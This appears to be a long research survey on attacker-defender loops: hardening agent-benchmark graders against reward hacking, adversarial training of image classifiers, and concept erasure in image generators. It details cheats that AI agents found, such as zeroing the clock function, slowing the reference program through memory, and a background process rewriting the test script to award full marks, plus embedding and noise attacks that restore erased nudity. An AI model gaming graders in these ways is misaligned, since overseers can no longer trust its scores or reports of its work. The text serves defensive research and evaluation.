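A benchmark for agents sets tasks on a computer, and a grading program checks the results. Agents can often get full marks without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, one task asked for a script to identify failing disks from their diagnostic data. The test files had names like "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", so the agent wrote a script that used the names and ignored the data. Zhong and colleagues had three of the strongest models of the time try to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, without access to the grading code. The models found ways to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16%.

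In this loop, a bypass is a cheat and a patch is an edit to the grader. Three AI agents take turns:

- The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts per round, and the later attempts can draw on summaries of the earlier failures.
- The fixer studies a successful cheat and edits the grader to reject it.
- The solver does the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. If it fails, the loop undoes the edit and gives the fixer a record of what went wrong.

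The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row within a round, or after ten rounds. It can also stop if the fixer decides three times in a row that the supposed cheat was an honest solution.

Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, acted as both hacker and fixer. For the final tests, Zhong and colleagues used stronger models that couldn't see the grader. In some attempts, they gave the model a description of a cheat that other people had already published, and in others it had to come up with its own.

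The loop was tested on two benchmarks. In one, KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and the score is the time a reference program takes divided by the time the agent's program takes. One published cheat replaces the computer's clock function with one that always returns zero, which makes the agent's program seem infinitely fast. Before the loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 62% of 133 attacks based on 15 published cheats. Without hints, it succeeded 76% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 61% of the time. After the loop, all three rates were 0%.

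Terminal Bench is a set of varied command-line tasks. On 77 of them, the success rate of published cheats fell only from 50% to 39%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own cheats from 39% to 17%. At least one of eight published cheats still worked on 92% of the tasks.

### Source access and shared patches

Zhong and colleagues gave the loop two advantages over a simple version. The hacker could read the grader's source code, which the models in the final tests could not read. The loops for different tasks also shared patches. When a fixer found a repair that would help other tasks, it added the repair to a common store, and the other fixers could import it.

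Access to the source code helped the hacker find cheats that attackers without it would rarely think of. On one KernelBench task, the scoring formula showed that slowing down the reference program would raise the hacker's score. The hacker found that program in the computer's memory and made it do useless work, for an apparent speed-up of 93,862 times. The loops with source access produced this kind of cheat twice, while no model produced one in 49 attempts without the source code.

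The table gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rates, in per cent, with each advantage switched on or off. (The Terminal Bench figures combine several runs, so they differ slightly from those above. Zhong and colleagues report no Terminal Bench run with neither advantage.)

| Loop | KernelBench, published cheats | KernelBench, own cheats | Terminal Bench, published cheats | Terminal Bench, own cheats |
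|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 62 | 76 | 51.6 | 42.3 |
| Neither advantage | 52 | 20 | – | – |
| Shared patches only | 6 | 0 | 56.2 | 22.3 |
| Source access only | 2 | 0 | 45.9 | 24.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 39.5 | 16.9 |

On KernelBench, either advantage alone was almost enough. With neither, the hacker gave up after two rounds, at which point more than half of the attempts using published cheats still worked. Claude Opus 4.7's own cheats also succeeded as often as they had before the loop, so those patches covered little beyond what this hacker had tried.

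On Terminal Bench, published cheats succeeded slightly more often after a loop with shared patches but no source access. The increase was clearer, at 7.8 percentage points, once a language model had separated real cheats from honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues think the patches added new command-line scripts that the cheats could hijack. If so, the patches created new vulnerabilities, as Honeywell's repairs to Multics did.

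### What makes a patch general

The two benchmarks compare better with each other than with Go, because the same model wrote code patches for both. An obvious difference is how much code their tasks share. All 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment used the same grader, so a better check on the clock protected every task. The common store collected 171 changes that fixers had made while working on 45 tasks. Zhong and colleagues ran their final tests on one task, whose grader contained 15 of these changes, all from 13 other tasks.

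Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, and the tasks share only some routine code for running them. A test that makes sure a script reads disk data doesn't protect a task about a web server. The loop therefore has to find and repair many weaknesses separately, with at most ten rounds for each task.

A patch made from one attack stops others that share its weakness only if it changes the cause of that weakness. If KataGo's developer is right about the counting, ring attacks share a weakness too, and nine patches failed to remove it. Training on lost games rewards any adjustment that wins those games, and a network can win them by learning exceptions for certain rings while continuing to miscount the others. A programmer, by contrast, can change the faulty step directly. For example, the final KernelBench grader saves its own copies of basic functions before it loads the agent's code,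 so later tampering with those functions doesn't affect it. It also runs the reference program and the agent's program in separate processes, which prevents the agent's program from slowing down the reference by reaching into its memory.

On Terminal Bench, the fixer often could not remove the cause. The tests run in the same virtual computer the agent has been using, so the agent can tamper with it in advance. The most successful published cheat leaves a small program running in the background. When the grader's test script appears, the program overwrites it with a single line that awards full marks. This cheat still worked in 73% of attempts after the loop, down from 87%. A fixer can add checks for such programs, but running the tests on a clean machine would prevent all cheats of this kind.

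*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) separates grading from the agent's workspace before the loop begins. A cheat then has to work through the agent's output or the way the grader checks it. A hacker that can read the grader's code attacks each new version, so the loop can focus on mistakes in the checks.

Some tasks have no good fix in the grader. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. No test run inside the virtual computer can distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion.

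The third factor is the attacker's access. In the hacker-fixer loop, the attacker could read code that outsiders could not, so it could find weaknesses before a stronger model found them by trial and error. In the Go experiments, the attackers in the loop had the same access as the later ones. They also needed a long training run to find each variation, so KataGo had only a few to learn from.

### Other explanations for the contrast

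Some of the success on KernelBench came from patches that rejected nearly everything. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver on this benchmark with a fixed reference solution. That solution didn't submit custom code in the standard way, so the loop didn't detect when patches blocked the standard method. The final grader rejected every honest solution in the test set. The researchers then showed the fixer one of these solutions and had it relax the grader. Acceptance of honest solutions rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, about what it had been before the loop, and every attack still failed.

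The same relaxation had a very different effect on the fifth-iteration grader, raising the success rate of published cheats from 5% to 41% and that of Gemini's own cheats from 0% to 61%. Most of that grader's protection had come from being too strict. By the eighth iteration, the patches blocked the cheats without relying on excessive strictness.

On Terminal Bench, a language model did act as the solver, and it could veto patches that were too strict. The veto may have blocked some crude but effective patches. But the share of honest solutions that passed still fell from 76% to 65%, so the veto can't fully explain why more cheats survived.

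The tests also differed. People found all the published Terminal Bench cheats, which hijacked the system's own tools, while AI agents found some of the KernelBench ones. Zhong and colleagues found that their patches were much more effective against the kinds of cheats that agents find. On KernelBench, a cheat also counted as a success only if it produced an apparent speed-up of at least 12 times. A cheat that faked a fivefold speed-up would have counted as a failure, though it could still distort a ranking.

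Huang and colleagues' repairing agent fixed nine of the ten flaws in the pharmacy program, but their chatbot filter stopped only 45% of attacks. This fits the idea that code is easier to patch in a general way, but the two numbers measure different things. The first is the number of repairs to a fixed list of flaws, while the second is the share of attacks stopped after the attacker had adapted them to the current filter. The filter's rules did generalise to some extent, since later versions also stopped more of the attacks from earlier rounds.

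The same difference in testing weakens the contrast between KernelBench and Go. Zhong and colleagues generated their test attacks once and ran them against every version of the grader. They argue that this is fair because the models they want to defend against never see the grader or learn whether a cheat has worked, so those models would submit the same programs whatever the patches were. That is reasonable for an agent taking a test once, but an agent that trains on these tasks receives a score after every attempt and can learn what gets past the grader, much as the Go attackers learned by playing thousands of games against the patched KataGo.

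The 0% on KernelBench is therefore closer to the 0% that the original ring attacker scored after KataGo's first patches, before anyone fine-tuned that attacker, although the KernelBench attacks were more varied. The loop's own hacker came closest to an adaptive test, because it could read each new version of the grader. It was a weaker model than those in the final tests, and it was still finding new cheats after 14 iterations.

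## When the loop's own attacker becomes too weak: image classifiers

The hacker in the simplest KernelBench loop gave up while many cheats still worked. Adversarial training of image classifiers can stall in the same way, but the cause is easier to isolate because researchers can make the attacker stronger or weaker by changing the number of steps it takes.

In this loop a patch can also weaken the attacker, which relies on the classifier's own gradient. If training makes that gradient point the wrong way, attacks start to fail even though the attacker's search space still contains pictures that fool the classifier.

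### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole loop as one objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights, L the error, and E the average over all pictures. The attacker chooses δ, a list of changes to the pixel values, each no larger than ε, the perturbation budget. The inner maximum is the attack step and the outer minimum is the patch step. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as horses and trucks. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 8, written 8/255. A person can hardly see changes this small.

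If the inner maximum were small for every picture, no change within the budget could fool the classifier, including changes made by attacks nobody has invented yet. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum. No formula gives the worst attack on a deep network, so the developer has to search for it. A poor search underestimates the maximum, and training then minimises that underestimate instead of the true maximum.

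### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change within the budget and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)))

The attacker uses the sign of the gradient to move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the error, and "clip" brings any value that has gone over the budget back to the limit. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 and the budget is 8, so the attacker may set it anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the error keeps rising with brightness, steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which "clip" reduces to 108. The attacker recalculates the gradient after each step, so it can start lowering the value if that would now raise the error.

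Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of this size for each attack, then adjusted the weights once on the altered pictures. The proof that alternating best responses may never settle assumed full retraining between attacks instead. Danskin's theorem supports their method because, for smooth functions, an adjustment that reduces the error at the worst δ also reduces the inner maximum. The theorem's conditions don't hold exactly for deep networks, but the error on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

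Mądry and colleagues checked the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in widely separated places, but their errors were very similar and none was exceptionally large. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

Their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The attack used in training still often succeeded when training ended, so the loop was clearly unfinished.

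Size mattered too. Small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, although they could learn the ordinary task.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Each step of the attack needs its own gradient calculation, so a seven-step attack makes training several times slower. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is quicker because it takes a single step of size ε from the original picture. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers against FGSM, then attacked each finished classifier using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures labelled correctly, with step sizes in units of 1/255.

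| Attack used in training | No attack | 50-step attack | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original picture | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| Same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
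| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

The first two rows show the same kind of training run before and after what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. About two-thirds of the way through, the classifier resisted the 50-step attack on 38.86% of pictures. By the end it resisted on none, and the change took only a couple of passes through the training pictures. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) recorded a similar collapse around the thirteenth pass, when accuracy suddenly dropped under a ten-step attack and jumped under the one-step attack used in training. A developer who tested only against the one-step attack would have seen the run's best results just as the defence failed.

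A loss surface maps how the classifier's error changes as the attacker changes the picture. A simplified one shows how both can happen at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker can only brighten one pixel, by up to 8, and that the classifier gets the label wrong when the error exceeds 1.

| Change to the pixel | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error before the collapse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
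| Error after the collapse | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In both cases the error rises as the pixel starts to get brighter, so the one-step attacker jumps straight to a change of 8. The error there is 0.8 before the collapse but 0.1 afterwards, lower than for the unaltered picture, because the error now peaks at a change of 4 and then falls. An attacker taking steps of 2 fools the collapsed classifier on its first step and reaches the peak on its second. The peak formed because the attacker used in training only ever tried a change of 8, so training didn't keep the error low at 4.

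The experiments support this explanation. A single full step from the original picture changes almost every pixel value by exactly the budget. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed classifier, the successful changes tended to lie between zero and the limit, while against a healthy classifier they were mostly near the limit. When the attack started from a random point, a step of 8 often ended inside the budget, and training did not collapse. A step of 16 always overshot, so clipping put every value at the limit, and training collapsed again.

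Wong and colleagues concluded that the in-loop attacker can be weak as long as its attacks cover the full range of allowed changes to the image. Their one-step loop with a random start came within five percentage points of seven-step training in less than a fifth of the time. They also found that running a five-step attack on one batch of training images after each pass detects the collapse as soon as it happens and takes little compute.

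The random start only partly solved the problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) raised the budget to 12/255, and accuracy after one-step training with a random start fell to 0.00% under a strong test, although the classifier still labelled 61.65% of unaltered pictures correctly. Two newer one-step methods kept 30% and 32% accuracy under attack. The same collapse occurs with attackers that change only a few pixels. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), basic one-step training left three networks with 0.0% to 0.8% accuracy under attack, and a method that smooths the error raised this to between 59% and 79%. Later work on the problem includes *SORA* (2026).

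### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes a model hard to search by gradient without removing the inputs that fool it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found this masking in a large image classifier that had trained on one-step attacks. A plot of the error around a picture showed a surface so sharply curved that the gradient at the picture was a poor guide to the errors further away. In the one-pixel example, the error could dip slightly just above zero. The slope at zero would then lead the attacker to darken the pixel, which is the wrong direction. Even a many-step attacker might get stuck if it always began at zero, which is one reason for random starts.

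Developers can also cause masking through the design of a defence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways:

- The defence includes an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding.
- It changes the picture or the network at random, so the gradient differs each time.
- It runs the picture through so many stages of calculation that the gradient shrinks almost to nothing or becomes enormous.

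An attacker who knows the defence can often get round these obstacles, for instance by treating the rounding step as smooth or by averaging the gradient over many random runs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. It also presented attacks for each type of masking.

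Two checks can help reveal masking. An attack that only tries inputs should do worse than one with full access to the weights. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. The other check is to remove the budget, so that the attacker can replace the picture entirely and accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tested classifiers for reading marks on ballots, one many-step attack with no effective limit still left a classifier with 16% accuracy. The attack was failing, so its results with a small budget couldn't be trusted either.

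Passing such checks is weaker evidence than failing them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a popular list of five signs misses some cases of gradient obfuscation, particularly in defences that add random noise.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Even a thorough search covers only the changes the budget allows. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly protection fades beyond that budget. They trained one small network with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 and a second in the ordinary way, then attacked both with a stronger version of PGD. The figures are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test pictures that each network labelled correctly.

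| Largest change per pixel value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against changes up to 8 | 84.6 | 77.7 | 68.9 | 49.1 | 28.1 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary training | 94.4 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

The training also protected against smaller changes and, to some extent, against changes larger than the limit. At 12/255 the trained network was still far more accurate than the ordinary one was at 2/255, but doubling the budget reduced its accuracy to about that of random guessing among ten categories.

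The protection also partly carries over to attacks with a different kind of limit. The same network scored 60.0% against an attacker limited in the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. Classifiers designed for that kind of attack average 76.4% on the main public leaderboard, though many of them are larger.

Attacks that change a few pixels by any amount are much less like the attacks used in training. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) let attackers change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture. A classifier trained with the usual limit on how much each pixel can change kept only about 7% to 16% accuracy under the most effective attacks. One trained on few-pixel attacks kept 32% to 35%, but less effective attacks left it at about 75%, so the choice of attack could make it seem more than twice as robust as it was. Robustness transfers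 best between attacks that alter pictures in similar ways. Before the first patch to Dai and colleagues' classifier, for example, training on one kind of noise had made it far more resistant to another kind of noise than to warping.

### Robustness that held up

Against perturbations within the budget, adversarial training with a good search for attacks has held up much better than most other defences. Wong and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had broken training against PGD, although other researchers had broken many rival methods.

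Wong and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on an attacker. For very small networks, a program can calculate exactly how many pictures the network would misclassify under some allowed change. They ran this calculation on a network trained against PGD to classify handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range. The network's accuracy was 97.66% under the PGD attack and 96.7% by the exact calculation, so the attack had missed only about one picture in a hundred. A network trained with their one-step method and a random start did equally well, with an exact accuracy of 96.8%. The calculation was too slow for larger changes or for CIFAR-10.

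For bigger networks, the usual independent attacker is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The leaderboard *RobustBench* ranks classifiers by their accuracy under it. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a classifier trained with Wong and colleagues' fast method at 43.21% on this test, compared with the 46.06% they had measured with PGD. The drop was larger for one of the newer one-step methods, which scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack at the usual budget. Both classifiers lost only part of their measured robustness to the stronger attacker, whereas a collapsed classifier loses all of it.

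AutoAttack is public, so developers can design defences that happen to defeat it. RobustBench's maintainers therefore also invite adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence.

### Current accuracy and its cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench was 75.28% as of July 2026. Progress has been slow. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% in 2017, on a somewhat easier test. The record was 70.69% and then 71.07% in 2023, and it rose to 73.71% and then 75.28% in 2024. Bunzel found no models from after 2024 on the leaderboard.

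The last of these gains is uncertain. Amini and colleagues took the 73.71% classifier and added a step throughout the network that replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. Small changes to those values then have no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, and they designed an adaptive attack that avoids the flattened values. However, they report it only for a small network, and nobody has published the same check on the record-holder. In the small network, the added step had raised accuracy under PGD from 51.56% to 53.89%, and the adaptive attack lowered it only to 53.56%. An attack that doesn't use gradients also did worse against the modified network, which suggests that some of the improvement is real.

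*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives a different ranking, with the 73.71% classifier first. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of photographs, Amini and colleagues reported that their step raised another classifier from 59.56% to 62.12%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, give RobustBench's figure for the modified classifier as 58.92%, which would mean no gain. Neither source explains the difference.

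In the best classifiers, the main obstacle is now the failure of many patches to extend to new pictures, rather than a weak in-loop attacker. One of the 2023 record-holders labelled 93.4% of its training pictures correctly under a strong gradient attack, but only 73.9% of new ones.

More data helps with this, but training then takes a great deal of computing. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the 73.71% classifier by training on 300 million artificial pictures, with each training step using nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. They predicted from a series of smaller runs that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre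 chips.

In a small test, people also scored around 90% on the attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attack had changed about a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. A classifier would have to agree with some wrong labels to get a perfect score on this benchmark, so a sensible target is about 90%, roughly 15 percentage points above 75%.

Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The record-holder labels 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the best ordinary classifier 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from different network designs. When Bunzel compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. For about half of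 the models, Bunzel had to use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The loss has shrunk on CIFAR-10, where the ten most robust classifiers average 93.7% on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, the top ten still average 74.9%, compared with 96.1% for the best ordinary classifier.

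## When the attacker searches the wrong space: image generators

Adversarial training protects a classifier mainly against the kinds of change that the attacker tries during training. This limit can be much sharper in image generators. In one test, a generator that developers had patched against adversarial prompts withstood a prompt attack on all 95 test prompts. When the attacker supplied a new embedding instead of ordinary words, the same generator produced nudity for 63 of the 95.

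### From prompt to picture

Most research on concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight diffusion model from 2022. Each token in its vocabulary has a fixed embedding. A network called the text encoder combines the embeddings of a whole prompt into a numerical description. At each step, a second network, the noise predictor, estimates the noise that separates the current image from one that fits the description, and the program removes some of it.

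Someone who types a prompt can only use embeddings from the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had three words and each embedding had two numbers: (1, 2) for "cat", (2, 1) for "dog" and (5, 5) for "boat". Nobody could type the point (1.5, 1.5), but the networks would still calculate a picture from it. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, so the words in the vocabulary are a few scattered points in a huge space.

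Ordinary users also explore this space when they use textual inversion to learn a new embedding from a few photographs of, for example, their own dog. They can then use the embedding in prompts like any other word. An attacker can do the same with pictures of an erased concept and the model it was erased from.

Erasure often leaves such embeddings working because it changes the response to particular words. Let u be the original model's noise prediction without a prompt, and c its prediction for the prompt "church". The difference c − u is the direction that leads towards a church. A common erasure method called ESD trains the model to answer "church" with

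u − η(c − u)

where η sets the strength, so the word now leads away from churches. Nothing in this formula controls what happens with an embedding that never appeared in the training.

### Erasure loops

Receler, an early erasure loop, alternates between erasing a concept and learning adversarial prompts that bring it back. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its loop, AdvUnlearn, as a two-player game. The attacker looks for a bypass close to the original prompt, for example by changing a limited number of tokens. The developer then applies ESD to the altered prompt.

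The simplest version of AdvUnlearn reduced the success of a prompt attack on the erased concept "nudity" from 73% to 43%, but it damaged other pictures. The usual measure of such damage is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones into lists of features. If the features have averages m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, which describe how they vary together, then

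FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and sets with identical statistics score zero. The score also depends on the pictures in the test, so it is best to compare scores only within one study. ESD alone had an FID of 18.2, and the simple loop raised it to 26.5.

Zhang and colleagues responded by penalising the model for changing its output on a list of harmless prompts, and by patching the text encoder instead of the noise predictor. The patched encoder also works in other image generators, which they count as an advantage. But the noise predictor can still generate the concept, so anyone with the weights can restore the capability by putting the original encoder back.

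Two other loops search for embeddings more quickly. RACE finds each one in a single optimisation step. RECE calculates them with a formula and finishes in under a minute.

### Prompt attacks and embedding attacks

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on 95 prompts likely to produce nudity. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found nudity. The white-box prompt attack uses the erased model's weights and the black-box one doesn't. The embedding attack uses textual inversion.

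| Method | Ordinary prompts | White-box prompt attack | Black-box prompt attack | Embedding attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 14.1 |
| ESD, no loop | 3.2 | 43.2 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 14.5 |
| RACE | 3.2 | 30.7 | 11.6 | 83.2 | 20.3 |
| RECE | 4.2 | 53.1 | 9.5 | 46.3 | 14.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 15.8 |

AdvUnlearn is the clearest case of displacement. It blocked nearly every prompt attack, but the embedding attack succeeded 66.3% of the time, the same rate as against two erasure methods that don't use a loop. The gap was even wider when the erased concept was a tench, a freshwater fish. The prompt attack brought the fish back in 2% of pictures and the embedding attack in 91%, close to the original model's 97.2%.

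RACE's attacker searches for embeddings, so the wrong search space can't explain RACE's results. Its one-step search is probably too weak, as one-step searches often were in training image classifiers. After Srivatsan and colleagues used RACE to erase Van Gogh's style, the embedding attack succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% on the original model.

### More rounds

The obvious next step is to put a full embedding attack inside the loop. Srivatsan and colleagues do this in the first stage of their own method, STEREO. They erase the concept, learn an embedding that brings it back, and erase that embedding in the next round. They originally expected this stage to find bypasses, not to produce a usable model, and the third row of the table shows why.

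| Stage | Ordinary prompts | Black-box prompt attack | Embedding attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 14.1 |
| Loop, after the first erasure | 30.5 | 71.6 | 89.5 | 13.4 |
| Loop, after the last round | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.7 | 50.3 |
| One erasure from the original, ESD formula | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 38.1 |
| One erasure from the original, STEREO formula | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 15.7 |

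By the end of the loop, ordinary prompts and the black-box prompt attack had stopped working, but a newly learned embedding still succeeded more than half the time. The attacker in the loop searched the right space, but erasing the embeddings it found left many others that still worked. Each erasure also added to the damage from earlier ones, and by the end FID had more than tripled.

Some of the protection at that point may come from the damage itself. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that a model that can't draw a coherent picture is trivially robust. When they removed either of two safeguards for picture quality from their own loop, attack success fell to 0%, with an FID of around 90 (higher is worse).

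### Searching with the loop and patching once

STEREO's second stage discards the damaged model and keeps only the embeddings that the loop found. It then erases the concept once, starting from the original weights. To limit side effects, it uses 200 "anchor" sentences, written by a language model, that place the concept in different settings. Let a be the original model's noise prediction for an anchor, and b₁ to b_K its predictions for the K bypasses. Apart from a rescaling step, the erased model learns to predict

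u + (a − u) − (1/K) Σ(bᵢ − u)

If the anchor is "parachute in the sky", the second term leads towards a parachute in the sky and the third leads away from parachutes, which leaves roughly the sky. Averaging over the bypasses stops them from overwhelming the anchor.

With two bypasses from the loop, this reduced the embedding attack's success rate to 4.2%, and the white-box prompt attack also succeeded 4.2% of the time. FID rose only from 14.1 to 15.7, though another table by Srivatsan and colleagues gives 15.1 for the same model. The whole procedure took 42 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 147 minutes for a fast version of AdvUnlearn.

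Patching once was not enough by itself. When Srivatsan and colleagues gave the same bypasses to ESD, the embedding attack still succeeded 35.8% of the time and FID reached 38.1. The new formula also needed the bypasses the loop found. The embedding attack succeeded 46.3% of the time without any bypasses and 8.4% of the time with one. The anchors mattered just as much, since the attack succeeded 41.1% of the time with two bypasses but a single anchor. It is encouraging that two bypasses were so effective, because this suggests that many of the embeddings that produce nudity share a direction that one patch can block.

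### Independent tests of STEREO

Other researchers have confirmed STEREO's resistance to embedding attacks. Yin and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, measured an attack success rate of 5.6% for nudity against STEREO, compared with 57.8% against AdvUnlearn and 71.1% against RACE. Lu and colleagues found a similar rate for STEREO, 6.3%, for objects and painters' styles.

Its resistance to prompts has held up less well. Two white-box prompt attacks succeeded about 30% of the time in Yin and colleagues' tests. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.1% for one and 45.8% for the other. Differences in the test prompts and in what counts as nudity probably explain part of the gap. Srivatsan and colleagues counted only four kinds of exposed body part, while Yin and colleagues counted any body part the detector reported.

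Prompts worked better than embeddings, even though the embedding space contains every word in the vocabulary. The embedding attack learns one new embedding and adds it to every prompt, whereas the white-box prompt attacks optimise each prompt separately. An attack that searches a larger space can therefore miss bypasses that a more thorough search of a smaller space finds.

Studies also disagree about how much STEREO harms other pictures. Li and colleagues found that FID rose by 1.6 points, the same rise that Srivatsan and colleagues found, but *SuMa* (2025) describes STEREO's FID as nearly double that of ordinary erasure methods. FID may also be the wrong measure, because it compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures and so can miss the loss of particular subjects. In tests by Lu and colleagues, STEREO harmed unrelated concepts much more than lighter methods did. For example,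 erasing Van Gogh also damaged pictures of churches and pictures in Picasso's style.

A newer method may avoid much of this damage. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports 81.1% accuracy on unrelated concepts, compared with about 52% for STEREO. The erased concept returned in 9.4% of pictures when the edited model finished an image that the original model had begun, and in 7.0% with added noise.

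### Faster loops

Yin and colleagues' own method, S-GRACE, erases a concept in four minutes. Its in-loop attacker saves time by judging each embedding on a single noisy picture, and recovers some of the lost accuracy by favouring embeddings close in meaning to the concept's name. Prompt attacks on nudity succeeded 6% to 15% of the time against S-GRACE, less often than against STEREO, but the embedding attack succeeded 59.9% of the time. Yin and colleagues blame the use of a single picture. The preference for embeddings close to the concept's name may also keep the attacker away from more unusual ones.

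To check what the in-loop attacker had found, they also generated pictures from its embeddings and scored how well each matched a description of the concept. The average score was low for both "church" (20.2) and "illegal activity" (20.8). The loop had almost erased churches within two rounds, so the attacker had little left to find, and a later prompt attack succeeded only 4% of the time. For illegal activity, the embeddings had missed the concept from the first round onwards, and the same prompt attack succeeded 73.5% of the time. A developer who looked only at the in-loop attacker's scores could have wrongly concluded that the loop had almost erased illegal activity too.

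AEGIS is designed to erase a group of related meanings instead of one word. Li and colleagues had found that erasing "nudity" with ESD barely changed the model's response to words such as "erotic". Three prompt attacks succeeded between 3.5% and 12.1% of the time on AEGIS, less often than on STEREO. The main experiments include no embedding attack, so they don't test whether AEGIS has the weakness that Yin and colleagues found in S-GRACE.

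### Attacks without text

An attacker can also choose the starting noise. If the program adds no randomness after the first step, the same noise and prompt always produce the same picture. The attacker can therefore start with a photograph of an aeroplane and run the process roughly in reverse to find noise that leads back to it. Image-editing tools already do this.

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Receler with ten everyday categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. The erased object appeared in 15.0% of pictures with ordinary prompts and 14.8% with adversarial ones, so the loop seemed to have dealt with prompt attacks. The figure rose to 56.0% with embeddings learned on the erased model, and to 94.4% with noise calculated from a picture and no prompt. That last figure is almost as high as the original model's with ordinary prompts.

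Access to the patched weights made a large difference for embeddings. Embeddings learned on the original model brought the object back only 12.4% of the time. Noise calculated with the original model still worked in 79.0% of cases, so an attacker could use it without seeing the patched weights if the program accepts noise from the user.

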